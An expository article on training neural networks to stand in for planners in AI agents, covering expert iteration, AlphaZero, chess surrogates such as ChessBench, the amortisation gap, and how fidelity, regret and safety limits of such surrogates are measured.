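# Learned approximators of planning and policy in AI agents, and how to verify them

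## Planning, policies and the networks that replace them

Planning means choosing an action by working out the consequences of each alternative. A chess program searches through lines of play, and a controller in a chemical plant solves an optimisation problem over the next few minutes of operation. Such planning often takes more time than the agent has. Engineers therefore train a neural network to produce the planner's answers directly, in a small fraction of the time, and let the network act. The explicit procedure is the reference planner, and the network that replaces all or part of it is the surrogate. How far people can trust a surrogate depends on what it replaces and what they want to know about it.

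### A robot beside a drop

A three-by-three grid is enough to define the terms. A robot starts in the leftmost cell of the middle row and has to reach the rightmost cell of that row. A crate blocks the center cell, and the floor ends below the bottom row.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | | | |
| Middle row | start | crate | goal |
| Bottom row (beside the drop) | | | |

The *state* is the information that the choice of action may depend on, which here is just the robot's cell. The *actions* are up, down, left and right, and a move into the crate or a wall leaves the robot where it was. After each action the agent receives a numerical *reward*, which is 10 for reaching the goal and 0 for anything else, including a fall, which ends the run. The bottom row is slippery, so each move begun there has a 1% chance of sending the robot over the edge. These rules define a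 Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

Later rewards count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, and the discounted sum is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. The grid uses a steep discount, γ = 0.9, so that the values are easy to tell apart. The *horizon* is the number of steps over which the agent acts or looks ahead.

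A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state onwards under a given policy. The *action-value*, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

A planner can choose its first move by trying every sequence of moves in its model of the grid. With four possible moves at each of four steps, there are 4⁴ = 256 sequences. Only two reach the goal, one going round the crate by the top row and the other by the bottom row. The top route earns the reward of 10 on the fourth move, after three steps of discounting, so going up has an action-value of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. The bottom route is equally long, but three of its moves begin on slippery floor, and each of these multiplies the value by 0.99. Going down therefore has an action-value of 0.99³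 × 7.29 = 7.07, and the planner returns "up". With a horizon of three moves, no sequence reaches the goal, so every action scores 0 and the search gives no reason to prefer any of them.

A planner can also work backwards from the goal. The top right cell is one move from the goal and worth 10, the cell before it is worth 9, the one before that 8.1, and the start 7.29. This method is called dynamic programming. Murphy explains that it finds the best policy when the model is known and the states and actions fit in a table. It produces a solved decision table, which lists the best action for each of the seven cells the robot can occupy before it reaches the goal. Neither method scales well. At 20 moves, the search has about 1.1 trillion sequences to try, and the positions of a robot arm do not fit in a table.

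### Paying for planning in advance

*Amortisation* means doing the computation for planning once, in training, so that each later decision needs only an evaluation of the network. The term came from research on probabilistic inference. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, described algorithms that do computation beforehand so that later questions about a probabilistic model can be answered quickly. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, applied the idea to human thought. They objected that standard inference algorithms have no memory, so answering the same question twice takes as much computation as answering two different ones. They argued that people store partial answers and reuse them.

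Gershman and Goodman tested this on 146 people, who judged whether officers in a military hierarchy would defect, given what other officers had done. When an easier question came before a harder one that contained it, a person's answer to the easier question helped predict their answer to the harder one (a correlation of 0.28). This did not happen when the harder question came first. The effect is modest, and the mechanism they had in mind was a store of past results, not a neural network.

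The version that fits planners is in Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*. A family of problems shares an objective f, and each context x has its own best answer:

y*(x) ∈ argmin over y of f(y; x)

A conventional solver searches for y* at each new x. An amortised method trains one model to predict y* for every x in the family. In control, x is the state, y is the action, and f is the action-value with its sign reversed, so a policy network learns to estimate the action that maximises Q(s, a). Unlike a store of past answers, the network also outputs an action in states where nobody ran the planner, and its output doesn't show which states those are.

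A trained network can be much faster than the procedure it replaces. In an example from image modelling, Amos reports that a network took 0.4 milliseconds to solve a batch of 1,024 problems, while an optimiser starting from scratch took 8 seconds to reach the same quality. If planning takes time c per decision, the network takes n, and training takes T, the network saves time overall after T/(c − n) decisions. For a planner that needs one second, a network that needs a millisecond, and 100 hours of training, that is about 360,000 decisions. Often, though, the time per decision matters more than the total, because a robot that must act ten times a second cannot wait a second for a planner.

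An agent that replaces its planner with a network loses the record of how each move was chosen and the ability to adjust the search. The search in the grid leaves a record showing that "down" scored 0.22 lower than "up", entirely because of the risk of slipping. An engineer can also lengthen the horizon, change the reward or correct the map before the next move. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists quick adaptation to unexpected situations among the advantages of planning at the moment of decision, provided that the model is accurate. A network that maps a cell to a move returns only the move. If someone pushes the crate up into the top row, a planner with the corrected map goes straight through the middle, for a value of 9. The network still outputs "up" and then "right", and the robot keeps pushing against the crate indefinitely.

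Some networks are exceptions to this contrast because they can make use of extra computing time. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) describes a test on networks that had learned Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, with no planner built in. The experimenters held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so that the network ran for longer on the same input. Results on levels of medium difficulty improved by about 5% for one recurrent design, called DRC, and not at all for a simpler one. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that their network moves the player in circles at the start of a level, which gives it extra steps of computation, and that training encourages this behavior. These networks still don't give an engineer a list of rejected alternatives or a setting for the horizon.

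Some designs fall in between. Amos calls a model fully amortised if it cannot access the objective after training, and semi-amortised if it still uses the objective, usually over several rounds of correction. Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026), in *LePlanner*, built a semi-amortised controller for simulated control tasks. One network proposes five blocks of actions, another predicts where they lead, and the controller then corrects the proposal three times. Each plan takes 20 predictions. They mainly compare it with the cross-entropy method (CEM), a search that samples many plans, keeps the best and samples again around them, which takes 45,000 predictions per plan.

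The speedup in wall-clock time was far smaller than that ratio, between 3 and 49 times. The success rates also don't fully support the paper's claim to beat CEM in every comparison. On PushT, a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, LePlanner succeeded in 94% of trials and CEM in 34% when both replanned after every action block. When they replanned after every five action blocks, CEM succeeded in 90% and LePlanner in 88%. The abstract lists 98% for LePlanner on the same task. The preprint's evidence for faster planning is much stronger than its evidence for higher success rates.

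### What the network takes over

A network can replace the whole policy, taking in the state and outputting an action without running a search while the agent acts. *Planning with Learned Subgoals Selected by Temporal Information* (2024) describes two such systems for robot motion. One outputs a complete path and imitates RRT*, a planner that grows a tree of collision-free movements. The other outputs only the next joint velocities and imitates several planners. In the grid, such a network would replace the seven-entry table.

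A network can instead replace the evaluation of states, leaving the planner with a shorter search. With a horizon of two moves, the grid planner tries 16 sequences instead of 256. None of them reaches the goal, so the planner relies on the network's estimate of the value of the cell where each sequence ends. If the network gives the correct values, 9 for the cell above the crate and 8.82 for the cell below it, the two-move search produces the same scores as before, 7.29 and 7.07. If it gives the lower cell a value of 9.2, "down" scores 7.38 and the planner chooses it. The robot then goes the wrong way, even though the search itself contains no mistake and an engineer can retrace all of it.

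The last part a network can replace is the model of what happens next. The search itself may stay the same, but it runs on predicted outcomes. A model trained on runs in which the robot happened never to slip would put the chance of a fall near zero, and the two routes would look equally good. In the comparison by Bansal and colleagues, LePlanner and CEM both plan inside such a learned model, which predicts compressed representations of camera images.

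A policy network is wrong when its action differs from the planner's, and an evaluator is wrong when its value differs from the one a full search would return. A learned model is wrong when its predictions differ from what happens in the environment. Comparing it with the planner's hand-written model is not enough, because that model may also be wrong.

### Match, performance and limits

Calling a surrogate "correct" can mean that it matches the planner, that the agent performs well, or that the agent stays within stated limits.

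Matching is measured by *fidelity*, which is how closely the surrogate's outputs agree with the reference planner's on specified states, under a specified measure. Performance is measured by reward, often expressed as *regret*, the reward lost by following the surrogate instead of the policy it is compared with. Limits must be stated separately because the reward may not include them. In the grid, a robot that falls and a robot that never moves both earn 0, so an owner who wants to avoid wrecking the robot has to add a rule, such as that it must stay out of the bottom row.

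Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give a typical rule for a navigating robot: when an obstacle is straight ahead, the policy must never select "forward", for any sensor reading within a given margin of noise. This rule covers only a single decision, and they point out that a policy that is robust at every step can still end up in danger over many steps because errors accumulate.

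A network can match its planner in every cell and still earn a low return and enter the forbidden row. Suppose the planner's model leaves out slipping, so that both routes score 7.29. The planner breaks the tie by going down, and the network copies it exactly. On a wet day, each move that starts in the bottom row has a 50% chance of ending in the drop. The robot then arrives in only one run out of eight, for an expected return of 0.91, compared with 7.29 for the top row. It also enters the forbidden row on every run.

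With the 1% floor, a network that matches the sound planner in six of the seven cells but outputs "down" at the start earns 7.07 instead of 7.29. That 3% regret is good performance by most standards, but the network breaks the rule on every run, because the start is the one cell that every run passes through. If it outputs "right" there instead, it still matches the planner in six cells and keeps to the rule, but the robot pushes against the crate forever and earns nothing.

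Fidelity is still useful because it can carry assurance over from the planner to the network. If someone has shown that the planner performs well or respects a limit, and the network matches it closely enough in the states that the agent actually reaches, the result can apply to the network too. But if the planner is at fault, as in the wet floor example, an exact copy has the same fault.

Many policies learn from reward alone, by trial and error, with no planner to imitate, so they can be checked only for performance and limits. In a small problem, a researcher can still compute the table of optimal actions and compare the network with it, but this comparison measures regret, the reward lost by acting suboptimally, rather than agreement. Where two actions are equally good, a policy that takes the one missing from the table loses nothing. Similarly, Bansal and colleagues trained their controller,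 LePlanner, on the predicted distance to the goal and never on CEM's plans, so CEM serves as a baseline for success and speed rather than as the correct answer.

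## How a planner is turned into a network

The most direct way to make a surrogate is supervised copying. An engineer samples states, runs the reference planner on each one and stores the planner's answer as a label. Training then adjusts the network's weights in small steps to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels.

### Choosing what to copy

The engineer has to decide which part of the planner's answer to store. For the robot's starting cell in the grid, there are three obvious choices.

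| Target | Label for the starting cell | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Best action | up | How much worse the other actions are |
| State value | 7.29 | Which action earns it |
| Action-value | up 7.29, down 7.07, left 6.56, right 6.56 | The sequence of moves behind each number |

Left and right score 6.56 because the robot stays where it is and reaches the goal one step later.

A network that copies best actions is the quickest to use, since one evaluation gives the move. But its labels don't distinguish small mistakes from large ones. "Down" is 0.22 worse than the best action and "right" is 0.73 worse, even if the robot moves perfectly afterwards, but both are just labeled wrong.

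A state-value network outputs only the value of a state, so the agent needs a model of the environment to work out where each action leads. It then picks the action that leads to the highest value. Small errors can change that choice because neighboring states often have similar values. The cells above and below the start have values of 8.10 and 7.86, so the robot will go down if the network's estimate is 0.13 too low for the upper cell and 0.13 too high for the lower one. Action-values preserve how much worse each wrong action is than the best one, and the agent can use them to choose an action without a model, but the network has more to learn.

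*Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu et al., 2025) compared the three targets in chess, using network designs from the study that introduced the ChessBench dataset. The training labels came from Stockfish, a leading search-based chess engine. When trained on positions from 10,000 games, the action-value network chose Stockfish's move in 31.5% of test positions, the best-action network in 22.1% and the state-value network in 21.5%.

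The action-value network had 26 times as many training examples, because every legal move in a position supplies one. These examples needed no extra planning, because Stockfish already scored every legal move to find the best one, and a best-action label omits the other scores. With 100,000 games, the action-value network's lead over the best-action network shrank to about three percentage points (39.8% against 36.6%), while the state-value network reached only 28.9%.

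Some planners also provide a distribution over actions. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) simulates many continuations from the current position and runs more simulations of moves that have gone well so far. The fraction of simulations that start with a given move, called its share of the *visits*, roughly measures how promising the move is.

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, tested this target on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. They trained two networks on 100,000 positions each, one on the most visited move and the other on the full visit shares. The networks predicted the search's move about equally often, in 47.0% and 47.7% of positions respectively. (The paper labels these figures as errors, but its figures for the top three moves are higher, which makes sense only for success rates.)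 Yet the network trained on visit shares was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger. Elo is a scale of playing strength on which a 50-point lead means an expected score of about 57%. Anthony and colleagues attribute the gain to the fact that training on visit shares penalises confusing two nearly equal moves less than making a serious mistake, and so concentrates on the decisions that matter.

The choice of states matters too. Positions from one game resemble each other, so Anthony and colleagues took only one from each game. They then let the network play and used the search to label the positions it reached, a procedure known as DAgger. Three more batches of 100,000 positions added 120 Elo points. The final network won 87 of 162 games against the search it was trained to imitate, which used 10,000 simulations per move.

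### Expert iteration and AlphaZero

Plain copying gives no reason to expect a network much better than its planner. *Expert iteration*, the method that Anthony and colleagues built on top of this copying step, improves the planner as well by putting the network inside it:

1. The current network plays games against itself, which supplies new positions.
2. A tree search, guided by the network, analyses each position.
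3. Training fits a new network to the results of the search.
4. The new network takes over the job of guiding the search, and the loop repeats.

*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes this as approximate policy iteration, a standard method in which an agent repeatedly improves its policy and then learns the improved version. Tree search improves the policy by looking many steps ahead instead of the usual one.

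The network greatly improves the search. In Hex, a search guided by the copied network won 97% of its games against the same search without it. The network made each simulation take about twice as long, but an unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of its games against the original unguided search. In later rounds, the networks alone comfortably beat the complete searches from earlier rounds.

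AlphaZero uses the same loop on a far larger scale. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe it, a single network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move, p, and a prediction of the result, v. The result z is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. At each step down the tree, the search tries the move with the highest total of

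Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q is the average value found so far after move a, P is the probability the network gives that move, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N(s) is the total for all moves in position s, and c is a constant. The search therefore visits a move often if its average value is high or the network gives it a high probability, and the bonus from that probability shrinks as the visits accumulate.

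When the simulations are over, the visit counts at the current position become the target π for the network's move probabilities. Training reduces the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a) + c′‖θ‖²

The squared term compares the predicted result with the actual one. The sum, called the *cross-entropy*, is smallest when p equals π. The last term discourages large weights θ, and c′ sets its strength.

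Suppose that a position has three legal moves and the search runs 100 simulations.

| | Move A | Move B | Move C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's probability, p | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Visits | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Target, π | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The network gave move A the highest probability, but the search found that B leads to better positions. The cross-entropy is −(0.3 log 0.5 + 0.6 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.2) = 1.09. Training moves probability from A and C to B, and the cross-entropy can fall to 0.90, when p matches π, but not to zero, because the target π is spread over several moves. If the network predicted a result of 0.1 and the player went on to win, the squared error adds (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 to the loss, and training raises v. The next search starts with B as the most probable move and can use its simulations to look deeper.

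The target depends partly on the network's previous move probabilities, P, because the search rule uses them. If the network gives a strong move almost no probability, the search visits that move only a few times, so its target is low. AlphaZero adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search to make sure it explores such moves.

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero for 700,000 steps, each on 4,096 positions. It then beat the 2016 version of Stockfish in a 100-game match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. But AlphaZero still searched during those games, at about 80,000 positions per second against Stockfish's 70 million. The network had taken over evaluating positions and choosing which moves to examine, but it had not replaced the search, so the match result doesn't show how well the network plays alone. A successor, MuZero, also learns the model that the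 search runs on.

### Predicting positions as well as moves

The targets so far describe only the current decision. Ye and colleagues also trained a network, DiffuSearch, on the moves and positions that follow. Each training example contains a position, Stockfish's best move, the position that results, Stockfish's best reply, and so on for four moves. Training hides a random part of everything after the first position, and the network learns to fill it in, a technique called *discrete diffusion*. During a game, everything after the current position starts out hidden. The network fills it in over 20 rounds, keeping the predictions with the highest probability and redoing the rest. The agent then plays the first move.

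With 10,000 training games, DiffuSearch chose Stockfish's move in 41.3% of test positions and had a rating of 1728 Elo, compared with 22.1% and 1075 Elo for the best-action network. With 100,000 games, DiffuSearch reached 48.7% and 1995 Elo.

Predicting future moves without the positions between them lowered accuracy to 15.1%, while adding the positions raised it to 41.3%. When Ye and colleagues replaced Stockfish's future moves with random legal ones, but kept the positions those random moves led to, accuracy fell only to 39.5%. When the future positions were random as well, it fell to 22.7%, about the same as with no future. Most of the benefit seems to come from learning how moves change the board, and little from copying more of the planner's good moves.

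Ye and colleagues also report that DiffuSearch beat explicit search by 542 Elo points, but the search in that comparison was weak. It ran 100 simulations guided by small networks trained on the same 10,000 games, and it stopped improving after about 50. They suggest that errors accumulated in the value network. Stockfish, which also searches, was rated 2689 in the same tournament. DiffuSearch depends on Stockfish for all its labels, whereas expert iteration produces its own.

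### Training past the search

A network trained to copy a search may not be the best network for playing without search. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) gives two reasons. The search's visit counts are a noisy guide to which move gives a searchless player the best chance of winning. The training positions also come from games played with search, and a weaker searchless player reaches different positions.

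They started from the released network of Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source engine in the style of AlphaZero, which learned its move probabilities from visit counts. They then let it play 1,024 games at a time against itself, with no search, and updated it after every move for 2,000 steps. Each update depends on how much the chosen move improved the player's expected score:

A(s, a) = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s)

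In this paper, v is the value of a position for the player about to move, from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. After a move, it is the opponent's turn, so 1 − v(s′) is the value of the new position s′ for the player who just moved. If v was 0.50 before the move and is 0.40 for the opponent after it, A is (1 − 0.40) − 0.50 = +0.10, and training makes the move more likely.

Training on this signal alone made the network's play collapse. From the opening position, a single sequence of four moves received 99.9% of the probability. A move that the network never tries can't earn a reward, so it can't come back. Miłosz and colleagues therefore added a penalty that compares the new probabilities π_θ with those of the original network:

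β Σₐ π_base(a) log (π_base(a) / π_θ(a))

The penalty grows without limit as the new network's probability for a move that the original considered promising falls toward zero. It replaces the more common *entropy bonus*, which rewards a network for spreading its probability over all legal moves, including bad ones. In some runs, moves were also chosen less randomly once the result of the game was nearly certain.

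| Network, playing without search | Puzzles solved | Elo compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original Lc0 network | 93.85% | 0 |
| New penalty, adaptive randomness | 94.87% | +11.7 ± 8.3 |
| New penalty, fixed randomness | 94.72% | +16.6 ± 8.3 |
| Entropy bonus, adaptive randomness | 94.90% | −5.8 ± 8.3 |
| Supervised training on puzzle solutions | 96.80% | −258.0 ± 9.1 |

The network with the new penalty and adaptive randomness also solved 81.4% of puzzles with a forced checkmate in four moves, up from 77.2%. The gains in playing strength are small. Miłosz and colleagues trained each configuration only once and picked the best of many settings, which they acknowledge probably inflates the top figure. A similar penalty with the two sets of probabilities swapped did equally well in play.

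The last row shows that copying correct answers to puzzles made the network better at puzzles but much worse at chess. This is apparently because puzzle positions differ from the ones that come up in its own games.

Fine-tuning with the new penalty mostly corrected near misses. Among positions where the original network had chosen the wrong move, it corrected about 41% of those where the network had given the right move a probability above 0.3. It corrected none of the 390 where that probability was below 0.05, where the network had effectively discarded the right move when it copied the search.

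### Where the regret comes from

The regret of a network that copies a planner has two parts:

V\*(s) − V_net(s) = [V\*(s) − V_plan(s)] + [V_plan(s) − V_net(s)]

V\* is the best achievable value, V_plan is the value of following the planner, and V_net is the value of following the network, all in the real environment. The first bracket is the planner's own regret, and the second is the regret from copying it. In the grid's wet-floor example, the planner's regret is 7.29 − 0.91 = 6.38, and a network that copies the planner perfectly adds no further regret.

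Copying regret can also be negative, because a network that departs from its planner's choices sometimes earns more than the planner. If the network in that example goes up by mistake and then follows the top row, it earns 7.29, and its copying regret is −6.38.

The training methods reduce different parts of the sum. Supervised copying reduces only the copying regret. Expert iteration also reduces the planner's regret, as long as each new network improves the search. Miłosz and colleagues switched from training their network to match the search to training it for the result of the game, which depends on the total regret.

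Copying errors have several causes. If L is the average loss over all the states that matter, it splits up as

L(f) = L(f_best) + [L(f_data) − L(f_best)] + [L(f) − L(f_data)]

Here f_best is the best function that the network could represent, f_data is the one that best fits the available labels, and f is the one that training found. Limited capacity raises L(f_best), limited data raises the first bracket, and imperfect training usually raises the second. The second bracket can be negative because stopping early can keep a network from fitting chance patterns in its data. The equation splits up the loss, not the regret, which also depends on which states the errors occur in and how much the choice of action matters there.

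Experiments can show which cause dominates. In Ye and colleagues' chess tests, the main problem for the best-action network trained on 10,000 games was a shortage of data. Adding layers didn't improve it, but training on ten times as many games raised its accuracy from 22.1% to 36.6%.

Expert iteration adds a further difficulty because its labels go out of date. Once the network has learned from one search, a better search is available. The old labels still contain useful information, and discarding them wastes the planning that produced them. Anthony and colleagues compared training on only the most recent 243,000 labels with training on all of them. Keeping them all was marginally better, so in Hex the extra data seems to have helped more than the outdated labels hurt.

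A new network may also make the search worse. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, guarded against this by accepting a new network only if it won at least 55% of games against the current best network. AlphaZero has no such test and updates one network continually.

### The amortisation gap

One network uses the same weights for every state, so an improvement for one state can make another worse. The resulting loss in performance is called the *amortisation gap*. In Amos's notation, where f is the objective to minimise, the gap for a context x is f(ŷ(x); x) − f(y\*(x); x), where ŷ(x) is the network's output and y\*(x) is the best output for that context alone.

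Suppose a car should brake with force 1 when it is a meter to the left or right of its lane's center, and with force 0 at the center. An optimiser that handles each position separately finds these forces. A network that can represent only straight-line functions of position minimizes its squared error by choosing a force of 2/3 everywhere, which is wrong in all three places, and more labels or longer training wouldn't help.

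Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured the gap in a different setting. A variational autoencoder is a model that explains each image by a set of hidden numbers. For every image, a network called the encoder outputs a probability distribution over those numbers in one pass. Cremer and colleagues compared its output q with the distribution q\* that they got by optimising for each image separately. Both distributions had to take the same simple form, which may not fit the true answer p. The total shortfall is then

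log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q\*]) + (L[q\*] − L[q])

where L is a score that can't exceed log p(x). The first part, the *approximation gap*, comes from the restriction to a simple form. The second is the amortisation gap. The split resembles the one for regret, with the separate optimisation in the place of the planner.

| Images | Approximation gap | Amortisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.43 | 1.34 |
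| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Simplified CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 14.75 | 37.47 |

The figures are in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. On the photographs, the shared network accounted for 72% of the shortfall, although that estimate is based on only 100 images. Cremer and colleagues measured these gaps on training images, so the gaps reflect limited capacity and imperfect training rather than a failure to generalise to new images.

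A larger encoder reduced the gap from 1.34 to 1.11 on the digits and from 4.22 to 3.09 on the clothing. But on new images it overfitted and did worse than a design that instead made the form of the distribution more flexible. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues for restricting the encoder, accepting a larger gap in training in exchange for better answers on new inputs.

Semi-amortised designs such as LePlanner can also shrink the gap for the current state without a larger network. They do this through rounds of correction, which the agent has to run at every decision.

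## Measuring how well the network matches the planner

Suppose a planner scores each of the four legal moves in a game position by the chance of winning after that move, and three networks are trained to reproduce those scores.

| | Scores for moves A, B, C, D (%) | Chosen move | Rank correlation | Mean value error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 60, 59, 40, 5 | A | | | |
| Network 1 | 58, 61, 41, 6 | B | 0.67 | 1.5 | 1 |
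| Network 2 | 90, 20, 30, 50 | A | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| Network 3 | 58, 57, 40, 61 | D | 0 | 15 | 55 |

Value error and regret are in percentage points. Network 1 almost reproduces the planner's scores, but it reverses the order of two nearly equal moves and so picks a different move from the planner. Network 2 picks the planner's move even though most of its scores are far off. Network 3 scores three of the four moves accurately but plays the losing move.

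### What each measure leaves out

*Action agreement* is the share of test states in which the surrogate picks the planner's action. By this measure, Network 2 is fully correct and Networks 1 and 3 are equally wrong. In control problems, where an action is a continuous quantity such as a valve setting, the surrogate's and planner's actions are almost never identical, so engineers measure the distance between them instead.

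The highest possible agreement can also be below 100%. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the moves of human chess players, and it got a record 57.1% of them right. But people choose different moves in the same position, so no predictor could get them all. The same applies to a planner that uses random numbers and can return different moves for the same state.

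*Rank correlation* compares the order in which the planner and the surrogate rank all the actions. The usual version, Kendall's τ, looks at every pair of actions:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

Kendall's τ runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Four moves make six pairs, and Network 1 gets one of them wrong, so its τ is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Networks 2 and 3 each get three pairs right and three wrong, so their τ is 0. They score the same although one plays the best move and the other the worst, because τ doesn't account for where in the ranking the mistakes fall or how much value they lose.

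*Value error* is the difference between the surrogate's scores and the planner's. A large error can be harmless: adding 20 points to every score leaves the choice of move unchanged. A small average can hide one bad score, as with Network 3. The largest error is more informative than the average. If no score Q̂ is off by more than ε, then the surrogate's choice â is at most 2ε worse than the best action a\*:

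Q(a\*) ≤ Q̂(a\*) + ε ≤ Q̂(â) + ε ≤ Q(â) + 2ε

The middle step holds because â has the surrogate's highest score. So if the *action gap*, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions, is more than 2ε, the surrogate must pick the best action.

For planners that return probabilities, the usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

D(π‖p) = Σₐ π(a) log (π(a) / p(a))

Here π holds the planner's probabilities and p the network's. The divergence is the part of the cross-entropy loss that training can remove. In the earlier example of a search with 100 simulations, it is 1.09 − 0.90 = 0.19. It rises only slightly when the network puts a little probability on moves the planner never plays. If the network gives 1% to such a move and otherwise keeps the planner's proportions, the divergence is only 0.01, although it would be infinite with π and p swapped. An agent that always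 takes the most probable action will never play that move, but one that draws its actions at random from p will play it on average once in every hundred decisions.

Regret directly measures how much value a wrong choice loses, but calculating it requires the true values. The table uses the planner's own scores, which can be wrong. In the wet-floor example, the bottom route has zero regret according to the planner's scores, but its real regret is 6.38. To measure real regret, an engineer has to run the surrogate and the comparison policy in the environment, often many times if the events that cause large losses are rare.

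### Which states count

Action agreement does not measure how much each disagreement affects the outcome. Suppose a warehouse robot moves between 100 cells, and every route to the loading bay goes through one doorway next to an open lift shaft. A surrogate that matches the planner everywhere except the doorway, where it steps into the shaft, has 99% action agreement, but every run ends with the robot at the bottom of the shaft. Another surrogate matches the planner in only 50 cells. In the other 50, two moves lead to the loading bay equally fast, and the surrogate takes the one that the planner's tie-breaking rule passes over, so its regret is zero despite 50% agreement.

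Weighting each state by how often the robot visits it does not fix this. If the doorway is the tenth cell of every run, the dangerous surrogate still agrees with the planner on nine out of ten decisions.

An engineer can take the test states from the planner's own runs, from the surrogate's runs, or from the whole set of possible states. The planner's runs are convenient because they already contain the planner's choices. But once the surrogate makes a different move, it may reach states that the planner never visits, and its errors can then build up from step to step. Testing on the surrogate's own runs includes those states, but it requires running the planner on every state the surrogate reaches and repeating this after each round of training. A claim about worst-case error has to cover all possible states, but there are usually too many to check one by one, and an average over them mostly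 reflects situations that never arise.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, show how much the answer depends on this choice. They trained one 270-million-parameter network on best-move labels from ChessBench, a dataset of chess positions scored by Stockfish, and tested it on several kinds of position.

| Positions | Network plays Stockfish's first choice | Network plays one of Stockfish's top ten |
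|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary test positions | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Boards with up to 15 knights and 4 rooks | 2.0% | 13.8% |

Agreement is higher on puzzles than on ordinary positions because each step of a puzzle normally has only one good move. Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back row, and a starting position usually offers many reasonable moves, so low agreement with the first choice is weak evidence of poor play. The top-ten column overstates agreement for these positions because they have only about 20 legal moves, and a random move would land in the top ten about half the time.

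On the boards full of knights, the network still made legal moves 90.2% of the time but almost never good ones. Mészáros and colleagues graded the moves with a newer version of Stockfish than the one that supplied the labels, and with different search settings, so some of the disagreement throughout the table is between two versions of the planner.

### ChessBench

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, created ChessBench to test how well a network can learn to reproduce the results of a search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and ran Stockfish 16 for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. Producing the resulting 15.3 billion labels, each an estimated chance of winning, took about 8,864 days of computing time. They then trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict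 the labels. The largest, with 270 million parameters, scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without searching.

| Player | Puzzles solved | Tournament Elo | Lichess Elo against bots | Lichess Elo against humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9M network | 88.9% | 2025 | 2054 | |
| 136M network | 94.5% | 2259 | 2156 | |
| 270M network | 95.4% | 2299 | 2299 | 2895 |
| Leela Chess Zero, move probabilities only | 88.6% | 2292 | 2224 | |
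| Stockfish, as used for the labels | 99.8% | 2711 | 2713 | |

The largest network is further from its planner, Stockfish, than the puzzle scores suggest. It failed about 460 of the 10,000 puzzles, while Stockfish failed about 20. In the tournament, where the players met each other, the network rated 412 points below Stockfish, which corresponds to an expected score of about 9% for the network. The Leela network was just as strong as the largest network in the tournament, even though it failed more than twice as many puzzles.

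The rating of 2895 against humans is at grandmaster level and almost 600 points above the rating against bots. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the gap. People tend to resign lost positions, while bots play on and give the network more chances to make a mistake. The two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be on the same scale. Bots may also punish tactical mistakes more severely. Strong players who reviewed the games found that most of the losses to bots each came from a single blunder, which in a 40-move game is one bad decision in 40, similar to the doorway in the warehouse example.

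Tournament ratings are only relative, so Ruoss and colleagues fixed the scale by setting the largest network's tournament rating to 2299, its Lichess rating against bots. The match between the two figures is therefore not independent evidence.

Later tests ranked the networks in a different order. *CHSM8* (2026) reports 1,000 games for each network against Stockfish at a strength setting of 2000. The 136M network was rated 2584, the 270M network 2505 and the 9M network 2403. A player rated 500 points above its opponent is expected to score about 95%, so these ratings depend on the few points that each network dropped against one weaker opponent. The original tournament had a wider range of opponents, but the disagreement between the two results is a reason not to give much weight to the difference between the two larger networks.

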